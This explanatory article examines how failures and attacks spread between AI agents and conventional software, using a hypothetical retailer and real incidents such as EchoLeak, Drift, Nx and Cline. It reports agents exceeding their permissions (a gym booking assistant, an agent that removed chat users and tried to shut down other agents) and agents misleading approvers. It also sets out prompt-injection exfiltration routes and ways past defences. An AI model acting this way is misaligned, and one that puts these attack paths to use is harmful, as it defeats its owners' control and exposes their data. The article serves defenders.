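# Cascading failures between AI agents and conventional software

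## What an AI agent adds to a software system

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that runs it in a loop and lets it read data and take actions through other software. Companies use agents to answer customers, approve purchases and write code. To do this work, agents need connections to mail systems, databases, build pipelines and payment services, most of which contain no AI. A mistake or an attack can travel along those connections in either direction. In a cascading failure, one component's fault causes others to fail, so the total damage exceeds that of the first fault alone. A familiar example is a power grid in which one line trips, its load shifts to the neighbouring lines, and they trip too.

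Cascading failures existed long before AI agents, but agents give them new ways to spread. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand made this point in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They wrote that information now flows continuously between AI and non-AI systems, which blurs defensive boundaries and makes it hard to isolate AI risks from other cyber threats.

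### The parts of an agent

An agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison (2025) gives this definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, and thought most engineers would by then accept it. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as sending mail, querying a database or running code. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, similarly defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools.

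The model on its own only turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or send a message. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explained how the surrounding program supplies the rest in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model as a sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for pieces of text. The model produces new tokens in reply.
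3. The reply is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to run a certain command.
4. If it is a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole lengthened prompt back to the model.

The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool call. One request from a user can involve hundreds of rounds.

Step 4 matters most for security. Anything a tool returns, such as a web page, a customer's complaint or an error message, becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next action. The program, not the model, executes the call, so the program can also check it at this step. Designers do not always include such a check. The sandbox in Codex, an isolated environment that limits what commands can access, covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers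 have to enforce their own limits.

An agent's short-term memory is this growing prompt. Its maximum length is the context window, and when a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. For long-term memory, Willison recommends extra tools, which can be a file or database that the agent writes to and later reads. A note written on Monday can then become part of Thursday's prompt, or part of another agent's prompt if several agents share the store.

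Finally, an agent holds credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove to other software what their holder may do. A mail server that receives a valid token sends the mail without seeing the text that led the model to request it. Attackers can also steal credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that this is a particular risk where organisations never change them or share one among several agents. In a 2026 post, NIST described many of the difficulties with agent identity as the same ones that have plagued identity management for decades.

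### Boundaries, permissions and deputies

Security engineers had ways of limiting damage long before agents existed, and most of them start from a trust boundary, a line in a system where data or requests from a less trusted side must be checked before they cross. For example, a browser can send a bank any request, so the bank's server checks who has logged in and whose account it is before moving money. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, adds the condition that the check must cover every request, with no way around it, which is hard to achieve. The paper also places the model itself on the untrusted side of the boundary.

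Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task needs. A calendar bot breaks this rule if it can read everybody's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. Segmentation means dividing a system into parts with few, checked connections, so that a failure in one part stays there. Many offices do this with guest Wi-Fi, so a visitor's infected laptop can reach the internet but not the payroll server.

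A component can cause harm while staying within its permissions. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from the 1970s involving a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computing company Tymshare. The operators had given the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

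"Confused deputy" is now the name for any program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf when they lack that authority themselves. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, one from its operators and one from the user, and no way to state which one a given request relied on. Agents are in much the same position. A coding agent holds a credential for the company's code and acts on text from people who have no such credential.

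### Why a database can separate data from commands and a model cannot

Suppose a program looks up customers by pasting a surname into a command written in SQL, the language of database commands. SQL uses apostrophes to mark where text begins and ends, so when a customer enters the name O'Brien, the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the text and tries to interpret "Brien" as part of the command. Normally that produces an error, but an attacker who chooses the characters carefully can make the database run the attacker's commands instead. This attack, called SQL injection, has affected websites for nearly 30 years.

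Parameterised queries prevent this problem. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately. The database determines the command from that template alone, so it treats anything in the slot as a value and reads O'Brien's apostrophe as part of her name. Processors have a similar protection for memory, a hardware marker that stops them from running stored data as code.

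A language model receives standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, with no separate slot for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that there is only the "next token" inside the model, not data or instructions. Developers do label parts of the prompt. Codex, for example, gives each part a role, such as "developer" or "user", that indicates how much weight it should carry. But such labels work only as far as the model has learned to follow them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats role labels and delimiters as good engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary.

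Prompt injection exploits this gap by placing text in the data an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to build the separation between instructions and data into the model. An ordinary model gives a word the same initial numerical representation whether it comes from an instruction or a document. They applied a fixed rotation to the representation of every data token, so that data and instructions differ from the first layer onward. They then planted stray instructions in either the instruction part of the input or the data, and scored models on carrying out only those in the instruction part. Scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for the same models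 with ordinary delimiters. The average success rate of attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one prompt injection benchmark, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder one.

Those are real gains, and they came without any training against attacks. The models were small, at 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the exact figures are a poor guide to today's leading systems. A properly parameterised query prevents a value from ever becoming a command, but an attack that works 4.9% of the time can still succeed if the attacker sends a hundred emails.

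Even with better labelling, agents would still have to act on what they read. A bug report, for example, is data, but it is meant to change what a coding agent does next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that agents will often need to follow instructions they come across during a task, but says there is no deterministic mechanism for deciding when that is safe. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. David C writes, a little more cautiously, that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and that designers should treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". As of June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the security project OWASP considered the problem "unresolved", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).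 None of this is proof, but a design that is safe only if the model never confuses instructions with data relies on an assumption that most people who have tried to attack a model doubt.

### The shop example

A hypothetical online retailer has all these parts. Customers write to a support address. A support agent reads and answers their mail and writes tickets to a database. A coding agent reads the tickets. It can change the code repository, where the retailer keeps its programs, and the build pipeline, which tests new code and deploys it to the payments service. Both agents read from and write to a shared notes store. Each agent has credentials for the systems it uses, and the pipeline has its own credential for the payments service. In the initial setup, nobody approves changes before they go live.

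Now O'Brien emails to complain that the payment form rejects her surname.

| Step | Component | AI? | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mail server | No | Receives the email and files it in the support inbox |
| 2 | Support agent | Yes | Reads the email, searches the notes store for similar complaints, finds none and requests a new ticket |
| 3 | Ticket database | No | Stores the ticket through a parameterised query, apostrophe included |
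| 4 | Notes store | No, though agents write its contents | Saves the support agent's note that the form may reject apostrophes |
| 5 | Coding agent | Yes | Reads the ticket and the note, finds the rule that checks surnames and rewrites it |
| 6 | Code repository | No | Checks the coding agent's credential and records the change |
| 7 | Build pipeline | No | Builds the program, runs the tests and deploys the new version |
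| 8 | Payments service | No | Runs the new code and accepts O'Brien's card |
| 9 | Notes store | No, though agents write its contents | Saves the coding agent's note that the fix is live |
| 10 | Support agent | Yes | Reads that note and tells O'Brien to try again |

A stranger's email has changed the code that handles the shop's money, even though everything worked. On the direct route to the payments service, her complaint crossed between AI and non-AI components four times, and the conventional components all did their checks. The parameterised query protected the ticket database from the apostrophe, but the database then passed the same text, unaltered, to a coding agent with no equivalent protection. The repository confirmed that the coding agent had permission to make changes, but had no way to check whether the person who prompted the change had permission too.

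A malicious email could take the same route. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related case, also hypothetical, in which an organisation's agent triages support tickets. An attacker compromises a scheduling component that the organisation had connected without properly reviewing its permissions. Because segmentation is poor, the attacker moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

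Failures can also start without an attacker. In August 2026 an AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo that. In the shop, the support agent might misread a complaint and save a false note that both agents keep using. A slow pipeline might also trigger repeated retries that overload it further.

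Whoever runs the shop therefore has to start by finding the paths along which text and requests can travel, because they can't block a connection they don't know about. They then have to judge whether a failure is a fault of the AI or an ordinary security fault, estimate how far it will spread, divide the system to limit the spread, and restrict what an outsider's text can trigger. Finally, they have to test those barriers and be ready to stop a cascade and repair the damage when one fails.

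## Tracing where information can travel

Security engineers look for such paths through threat modelling, a structured search for what could go wrong in a system. According to No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, they usually define the system's boundaries first, then identify what needs protecting, map how data flows between the parts and list the threats. Agents change the mapping step most, because they can read a stranger's words from an ordinary database and follow them as a command.

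### Drawing the map

The map should show the system as people actually run it, and Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns against relying on the simplified version in design documents. For each agent, whoever draws the map lists:

1. every source it reads, including its own memory and the descriptions of its tools
2. every place it can write
3. every credential it holds, and what each one permits
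4. every program, agent or person that later uses what it wrote

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agent systems, points out that tool descriptions can influence an agent without containing executable code, so they belong on the list. The fourth item is the easiest to overlook. For instance, the support agent's settings don't mention the coding agent, so people find the connection only when they ask who reads the ticket database.

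For the shop, the lists come out like this:

| | Support agent | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads | Customers' email, notes store | Tickets, notes store, code repository |
| Writes | Replies to customers, tickets, notes | Code, build pipeline, notes |
| Holds credentials for | Mail, ticket database, notes store | Ticket database, notes store, repository, pipeline |
| Later users of its output | Customers, coding agent, itself | Payments service, support agent, itself |

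The next step is to turn the lists into a directed graph, in which arrows join the components. An arrow runs from A to B if text or a request from A can affect what B does, regardless of which one opened the connection. For example, the coding agent fetches each ticket, but the arrow runs from the ticket database to the agent. Firewall rules usually record which component opens a connection, so an engineer who copied the arrows from them would draw this one backwards.

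The next step is to identify who can write to each source. Anyone with an email account can write to the support inbox. Only the support agent has permission to write to the ticket database, but it records what customers tell it, so customers can in effect write there too. A safe rule is to trust a source no more than the least trusted person whose words can end up in it.

Finally, start from a source that outsiders can write to and follow every arrow out of it. In each round, add whatever the components already reached point to, and stop when a round adds nothing:

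| Round | Newly reached | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Inbound email | Outsiders write it |
| 1 | Support agent | It reads the inbox |
| 2 | Ticket database, notes store | The support agent writes to both |
| 3 | Coding agent | It reads both |
| 4 | Repository and pipeline | The coding agent can change both |
| 5 | Payments service | The pipeline deploys code to it |
| 6 | Nothing new | |

Information from an inbound email can reach all six of the shop's internal components, counting the repository and pipeline as one. If R(k) is the set of components reached after k rounds, then R(k+1) is R(k) plus every component that an arrow from R(k) points to. Each round either adds a component or ends the calculation, so a system with n components never needs more than n rounds. A small company can do this on paper, and a large one can do it with a few lines of code.

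"Reachable" means only that an arrow exists at every step. A malicious email may still fail because the model ignores it or the pipeline's tests reject the resulting code. A successful transfer is also not always a fault. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, count a transfer as a violation only if it exceeds the trust, authority, capability or stored state that the interface is supposed to allow. O'Brien's complaint, for example, travelled the whole route, as the shop intended. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on where an email's influence can go, provided no arrow is missing.

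The map also shows which precautions would be useless. If the retailer stopped the coding agent from reading tickets, for fear of malicious ones, all six components would still be reachable, because the support agent's notes also carry information to the coding agent. If a person has to approve a step, the arrow should stay on the map, with the approval as a label. *Agents of Chaos* notes that agents can undermine approval by giving misleading reasons or by spreading a dangerous action over several harmless-looking steps.

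### Why an internal database is not a trusted source

Conventional diagrams group components into zones by how much the organisation trusts them. In an example from No Starch Press, users reach a model through a web interface. The user's browser is a low-trust zone, the interface is medium-trust, and the database and model behind it are high-trust, where the engineers "can reasonably assume the data is accurate". That assumption fails when an agent reads the database and acts on the data, though it may be fair for a model that only answers its users.

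In the shop, the ticket database runs on the retailer's own server, requires a credential and accepts only parameterised queries. An engineer using these zones would mark both the database and the coding agent as high-trust. The arrow between them then crosses no trust boundary, so nobody thinks to put a check there. Anyone reading the diagram would conclude that a stranger's text stops at the support agent.

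A list of who can log in to the database doesn't show who composed the text in it. The support agent in the shop makes this easy to miss because it rewrites emails as tickets, and the database then lists the agent as the author. The record of where the text came from is therefore lost at the first step. Jing and colleagues want future tests of cascading failures to check whether such a record survives summarising and retrieval.

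One remedy is to draw more trust boundaries on the system diagram. *Every Component Passed Review*, a 2026 TROOPERS conference talk, put an agent's inputs, tools, memory and messages to other agents in separate zones and treated every hand-off between zones as a trust boundary. The speaker considered a diagram without these boundaries to be only an optimistic component diagram.

### Four ways agents break a boundary map

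Someone mapping conventional software can pay less attention to arrows that carry only data. O'Brien's surname, for example, is only stored in the ticket database. But an agent can treat data it reads as an instruction, so any arrow into an agent might carry a command. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares this to dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches and executes new code. Browsers do this with nearly every web page, but they can identify which site a script came from and restrict what it can access. According to the paper, agents can't reliably do either. Designers can't just ban the behaviour, since agents often have to act on what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a proper change of task differs from prompt injection in where the new instruction came from and how much it changes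 the task.

Agents also connect zones that the organisation meant to keep separate, because one agent often holds credentials for several of them. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, anyone can file an issue in a public repository, but only authorised users can read a private repository. Microsoft describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants there, in which a stranger files a public issue asking for information from a private repository. An agent working for a user with access to both repositories handles the issue and posts the private information in a public comment. Each request can pass GitHub's permission checks because the user is authorised to make it. The user already had access to both repositories, but a person would probably have wondered why a stranger wanted the information.

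A third difficulty is that a model's output becomes input to deterministic software, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database's query engine. These programs do exactly what their input specifies. Microsoft's *AI and agents* lists research in which prompt injection in the software used to build agents led to remote code execution, meaning an outsider could run programs on the machine. The shop's parameterised query avoids one version of this problem, but that protection would be lost if the retailer gave the support agent a tool that accepted any SQL command, because the model would then write the command itself.

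Stored text, such as a ticket or a note, can affect agents later and in a different place. A February 2026 experiment, confusingly also called *Agents of Chaos* (2026), shows how indirect the storage can be. A tester persuaded an agent that managed a chat server to help write a "constitution" for it. The document was on a website where the tester could edit it, and the agent's memory file contained a link to it. The tester later added instructions that led the agent to remove users from the server, send unauthorised emails and try to shut down other agents. The agent also shared the link with other agents without being asked. An inspector who read only the memory file would have missed the edits because the link stayed the same. So the map needs an arrow from every outside page that memory links to, and arrows that start from storage should have no time limit.

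### A map that changes while the system runs

An engineer can usually read a conventional program to learn which connections it uses. An agent chooses its tools while it works, so there is no fixed program to analyse, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe. Invariant Labs (2025), a research group at the security company Snyk, argues that engineers have to consider every possible combination of tools. The number of combinations doubles with each tool added, so ten tools allow 1,024 and twenty allow more than a million.

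A reachability map has an arrow for anything the agent's tools and credentials allow, whether or not the agent has ever done it. The calculation needs to follow each arrow only once, so it avoids counting combinations. However, it produces a lot of false alarms, since many of the paths it finds will never matter.

Invariant Labs tries to narrow these down with toxic flow analysis. This method builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools and marks each tool by how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. It then scores the sequences that would break security. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) explains that the method combines an agent's configuration with observations of agents in use. Observations help engineers find arrows they forgot, but a lack of observed use is a poor reason to delete one, because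 an agent that hasn't used its refund tool for six months can still use it tomorrow.

Invariant Labs and Snyk announced the method without figures for how many dangerous paths it finds or misses. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (April 2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, calls it a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths but rates it "Assess", the firm's label for things worth exploring. A person can draw the graph by hand without such a product, which is probably enough for a system the size of the shop.

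The map goes out of date whenever someone adds a tool or expands a credential's permissions. Suppose the shop lets the coding agent read the payments service's error logs. Some of what customers type into the payment form appears in those logs, so outsiders gain a second way to reach the coding agent, without going through the support agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say some agents can also create sub-agents without a person's involvement.

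Arrows can appear without anyone changing a permission. The same agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. The organisation reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent, and over time other agents start to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the procurement agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the requests come from a trusted agent.

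### The lethal trifecta

A complete map of a large company may contain thousands of paths, so someone has to decide which to examine first. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a short test for one kind of harm, data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside. On the map, such an agent has arrows leading in from a private store and from a source outsiders can write to, and arrows leading out to somewhere outsiders can read.

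Some outward channels are less obvious than sending mail. Willison also counts loading an image from a website, or showing a link for the user to click, because the web address can carry data.

The shop's support agent has all three. It reads strangers' emails, sees other customers' complaints, and sends replies. The coding agent has only the first two, since it reads customers' words in the tickets and has access to private code but has no email account. Private code could still leak if the coding agent copied it into a note and the support agent read the note and emailed the contents. Someone who checked each agent's tools separately would miss this route, so it is better to apply the test to whole paths.

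Willison listed 17 examples from April 2023 to June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that let data out. That protects the data, but the attacker may still be able to steer the agent.

Someone who can steer an agent can do many kinds of harm without an outward channel for private data. In another hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an employee asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has broad permission to change files, so it does both and destroys evidence that investigators might need. The removal of users in the February experiment didn't need an outward channel either. In the shop, a malicious email could lead the coding agent to break the payment form.

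The firewall example also shows that whether to trust a source depends on the action requested. An employee outside the IT department can be trusted with an ordinary request, but not with a request to delete security logs. A map that only separates insiders from outsiders would not have revealed the problem.

The trifecta therefore needs a companion test for damage. Microsoft recommends deciding early which actions a system should never take. The shop might list issuing a refund to a new account, deleting records and changing payment code without review. For each action, it then checks whether anyone who shouldn't be able to cause it has a path to it. The shop fails this test on payment code, however carefully it controls outgoing mail. The test also covers accidents, such as a false note that leads the coding agent to "fix" something that worked.

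### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. It answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have permission to read. In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract some of that information by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, traced the path through four components:

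1. The mail system delivers the outsider's email, which contains text and no malicious attachment.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Its retrieval step, which searches for relevant material, adds the outsider's email to the prompt alongside internal documents.
3. The model follows instructions in the email and writes an answer containing a reference to an outside image, with internal information inside the reference.
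4. The employee's browser, or the Microsoft program displaying the answer, tries to load the image automatically. The request carries the information to the attacker's server.

Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee only had to use Copilot normally. The attack involved all four difficulties with boundary maps. The email was data that acted as an instruction, and it could sit in the mailbox until an employee's question brought it into a prompt. Copilot could read both outside mail and internal files, so it connected the two. Its answer then became input to a browser, which loaded the image as browsers normally do.

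Microsoft had put defences along the route, including a detector for malicious instructions, a filter for links in answers and a restriction on where images could come from. The researchers found a way past each. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss says the basic design flaw was using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". GCVE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-32711*, classifies EchoLeak as a much older kind of flaw, the failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. Both descriptions fit, but Gruss's concerns information entering the model and the record's concerns information leaving it.

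The repair took about five months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, discovered further problems in May and then changed the service on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that the changes included removing some links and embedded images from outside content, and adding options to keep external messages out of Copilot's prompts in certain contexts. Those options remove a path into the model, but they also make Copilot less useful to someone who wants help with mail from customers.

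There is no known case of criminals using EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers. Microsoft runs the service and is in the best position to know, although a victim would probably have noticed at most a broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection taking concrete data from a production AI system. Researchers carried out the attack, so it is good evidence that such a path can work from end to end, but it doesn't show how often attackers use one.

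*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that researchers reported in June 2025. It affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. An email could cause the agent to collect information from the inbox and send it to an outside website. The request left from the AI provider's servers rather than the user's browser, so the user's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own network. A company that maps only its own computers would miss this path. The provider fixed the problem in August, and again there was no sign of real victims.

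Copilot had another such flaw a year after EchoLeak. Researchers at the security company Varonis chained three bugs in its search feature into an attack called SearchLeak, which The Next Web reported could steal emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. Microsoft rated the flaw critical in June 2026, and its notice, *CVE-2026-42824*, describes it as fully mitigated. SearchLeak started with a link instead of an email, but Copilot still had access to the same kinds of private data, and closing one route to an agent with that access does not close the others.

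## Telling AI faults from ordinary security faults

It isn't always obvious whether a failure along one of these paths is an AI fault or an ordinary security fault, as the two diagnoses of EchoLeak showed. Many organisations have separate teams for AI and security, and the label on an incident often determines which team is called in.

Suppose a malicious email leads the shop's coding agent to weaken the payment code and copy a repository password into a note, which the support agent then emails to the attacker. If the retailer treats this as an AI incident, the AI team rewrites the agents' instructions and perhaps adds a filter, but the attacker can still get in with the stolen password. If the retailer treats it as a security incident, the security team changes the password and restores the old code, but the coding agent still reads tickets containing text from strangers, so the attacker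 can use the same route again.

How a fault is labelled can also determine whether anyone responds to it. US federal law defines a security incident partly as something that endangers a system "without lawful authority". An agent that wrecks a database using permissions its owner gave it doesn't clearly meet that definition. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent causing harm, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam's *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026), a review of more than 80 responses to the agency's request for information.

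Three real incidents do not fit well under a single label of "AI fault" or "ordinary security fault". Here, a step in an incident counts as AI if a model's output determined what happened in it, and as conventional otherwise.

### Salesloft Drift: an AI product with no AI step

Drift is an AI chatbot owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Companies put it on their websites so that visitors can contact them. Many also connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. They did this through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account at another without knowing the password. The program holds a token instead, and anyone who steals the token can use it too.

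| When (2025) | What the attacker did | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March to June | Entered Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user | Conventional, as far as anyone knows |
| By early August | Entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens | Conventional |
| 8 to 18 August | Presented the tokens to Salesforce and copied customers' records | Conventional |
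| After copying | Searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems | Conventional |

The first two rows come from Salesloft's account, as reported in CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub, so the first label is provisional. The last two come from Google's report on the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

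Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline. The attacker entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days counting records and learning how the support system worked. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the copying job. Other logs survived, so Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support requests, and Cloudflare's engineers found 104 Cloudflare tokens in the stolen text. They replaced all of them and saw no sign of misuse.

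Those tokens could have spread the failure from Salesloft, through Cloudflare, to Cloudflare's customers. The attacker may already have tried to reach Cloudflare in a similar way, through another company. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attacker tried a token belonging to a Cloudflare customer, but it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests that the attacker could have taken it from another Drift customer.

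Victim counts differ. SC Media reported more than 700 organisations in ten days. Its later figure, in *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (July 2026), was up to 700 for a year-long campaign that also used other suppliers. Cloudflare says hundreds, which is probably as precise as the evidence allows.

None of this involved a model. A plain contact form holding the same tokens would have exposed the same records, so searching Drift's chat transcripts for prompt injection would not have revealed the cause. The July report lists two other suppliers with connections to Salesforce, Gainsight and Klue, as further routes into customers' accounts. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. Salesloft has an interest in that conclusion, and CyberScoop noted that the company hadn't explained why the tokens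 were in the cloud environment.

Responders urgently needed to know which tokens Drift held. Salesloft first said the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google reported that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it told every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August, six days after the attacker had finished copying its data.

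### Nx: a conventional attack that used the victims' AI tools

Nx is a free tool that programmers use to build and test JavaScript programs. In August 2025 an attacker turned it into a means of stealing their credentials:

1. The attacker proposed a change to Nx's code on GitHub. An automated workflow pasted the proposal's title into a shell command, so part of the title ran as a command. (Conventional)
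2. Through that workflow, the attacker obtained the token that Nx's maintainers used to publish on npm, the public library from which JavaScript programmers download packages. (Conventional)
3. On 26 August the attacker published malicious versions of Nx, which ran a script on each machine that installed them. (Conventional)
4. The script collected passwords, keys and tokens. (Conventional)
5. It also looked for AI coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and asked any it found to search the machine for files likely to contain secrets. (AI)
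6. It posted what it had gathered to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. (Conventional)
7. Attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. (Conventional)

By step 5, which news reports concentrated on, the attacker could already run programs on the victim's machine, and ordinary code had collected credentials in step 4. With the AI tools, the attacker didn't have to write a precise list of what to look for.

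In step 5, the script gave the tools a request the same way their owner would have. This wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because no document was disguised as an instruction. Better separation of instructions from data, like the rotation that Zverev and colleagues tested, therefore wouldn't have helped. Limits on which files the tools could read would have helped, provided the script couldn't switch those limits off.

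### Cline: one AI step, then a build pipeline

Cline is a free coding agent. Its maintainers had put an AI agent to work on GitHub sorting the issues that users reported. Anyone could file an issue, its title went into the model's prompt, and the agent could run commands. In early February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan published an account of how an outsider could get from there to Cline's publishing credentials. On 17 February someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline. Khan's account and the timing make the issue-sorting agent the likely way in, which gives this chain:

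| Step | Kind | What could have interrupted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider files an issue with instructions in its title | Conventional | Very little, since the project wants reports from strangers |
| The issue-sorting agent follows the title and runs the outsider's code | AI | Giving the agent no tool for running commands |
| The code leaves altered files in a cache, a store of reusable build files | Conventional | A separate cache for the agent |
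| The release workflow loads the files, which expose its publishing token | Conventional | Tokens that expire within minutes |
| The attacker publishes an altered Cline on npm | Conventional | Approval by a second person |
| Programmers install it, and it installs OpenClaw | Conventional | Blocking scripts that run on installation |

*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) describes OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents, as widely adopted but often insecure. OpenClaw isn't malware, so the roughly 4,000 downloads over about eight hours probably did little damage. The attacker could have sent something much worse by the same route.

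After Khan's disclosure, Cline's maintainers had removed the issue-sorting workflow and replaced credentials, but the credential the attacker held still worked. They had blocked the AI step of the attack but left a conventional step open, which is the first of the two mistakes the shop could make.

The Nx and Cline attacks began in almost the same way, with a title that a stranger typed on GitHub. The Nx workflow passed the title to a shell, so a fix similar to a parameterised query would have worked. Cline's agent had to read the title to do its job, so the reliable fix was to remove the agent's ability to run commands.

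### Are these threats new?

People who agree on what happened in such incidents still disagree about whether agents need a new kind of security. Victoria Pillitteri of NIST told a workshop that AI systems are in many ways "just smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra", according to OODA Loop's *NIST’s AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*. On this view, existing controls need adapting but not replacing.

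The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take a similar position in their guide of May 2026. They reason that AI systems face many of the same threats as other systems because they run on ordinary hardware and software and communicate over ordinary networks. The guide recommends least privilege and zero trust, which means not trusting a request merely because it comes from inside the network. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency and one of the six agencies behind the guide, put alignment with existing frameworks first in its list of the guide's recommendations.

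There is a good practical case for extending existing security frameworks to agents. An organisation that already checks credentials, keeps logs and rehearses its response to incidents can apply those habits to agents sooner than it can build a second system. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that this was the most common position in the responses to NIST. Many respondents were companies that would have to comply with any new regime, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

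The guide also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which suggests doubt that existing controls can make agents safe. It acknowledges that rules designed for people don't always carry over to agents and that the relevant standards are immature.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, argued to NIST that the threats differ in kind. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, gives five reasons:

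- An agent can change its behaviour because of what it reads, with no change to its code.
- It can act across many systems, so whoever controls it can do more than steal data.
- It often holds broad credentials that don't expire.
- It can misuse legitimate access from the inside, in small steps that each break no rule.
- Several agents can produce behaviour together that nobody designed into any one of them.

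These vary in strength. The second is largely a matter of degree, since an attacker with an administrator's password can also act across many systems. The third describes Drift's tokens quite well, but no agent was involved in Drift's theft, so the problem is serious but not new. The fourth has a human precedent in disloyal employees, although Mallah argues that an agent has no colleagues to notice that it is acting strangely. For the fifth, Hayum and colleagues point to the 2010 Flash Crash, when the US stock market lost nearly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, partly because of trading algorithms far simpler than language models.

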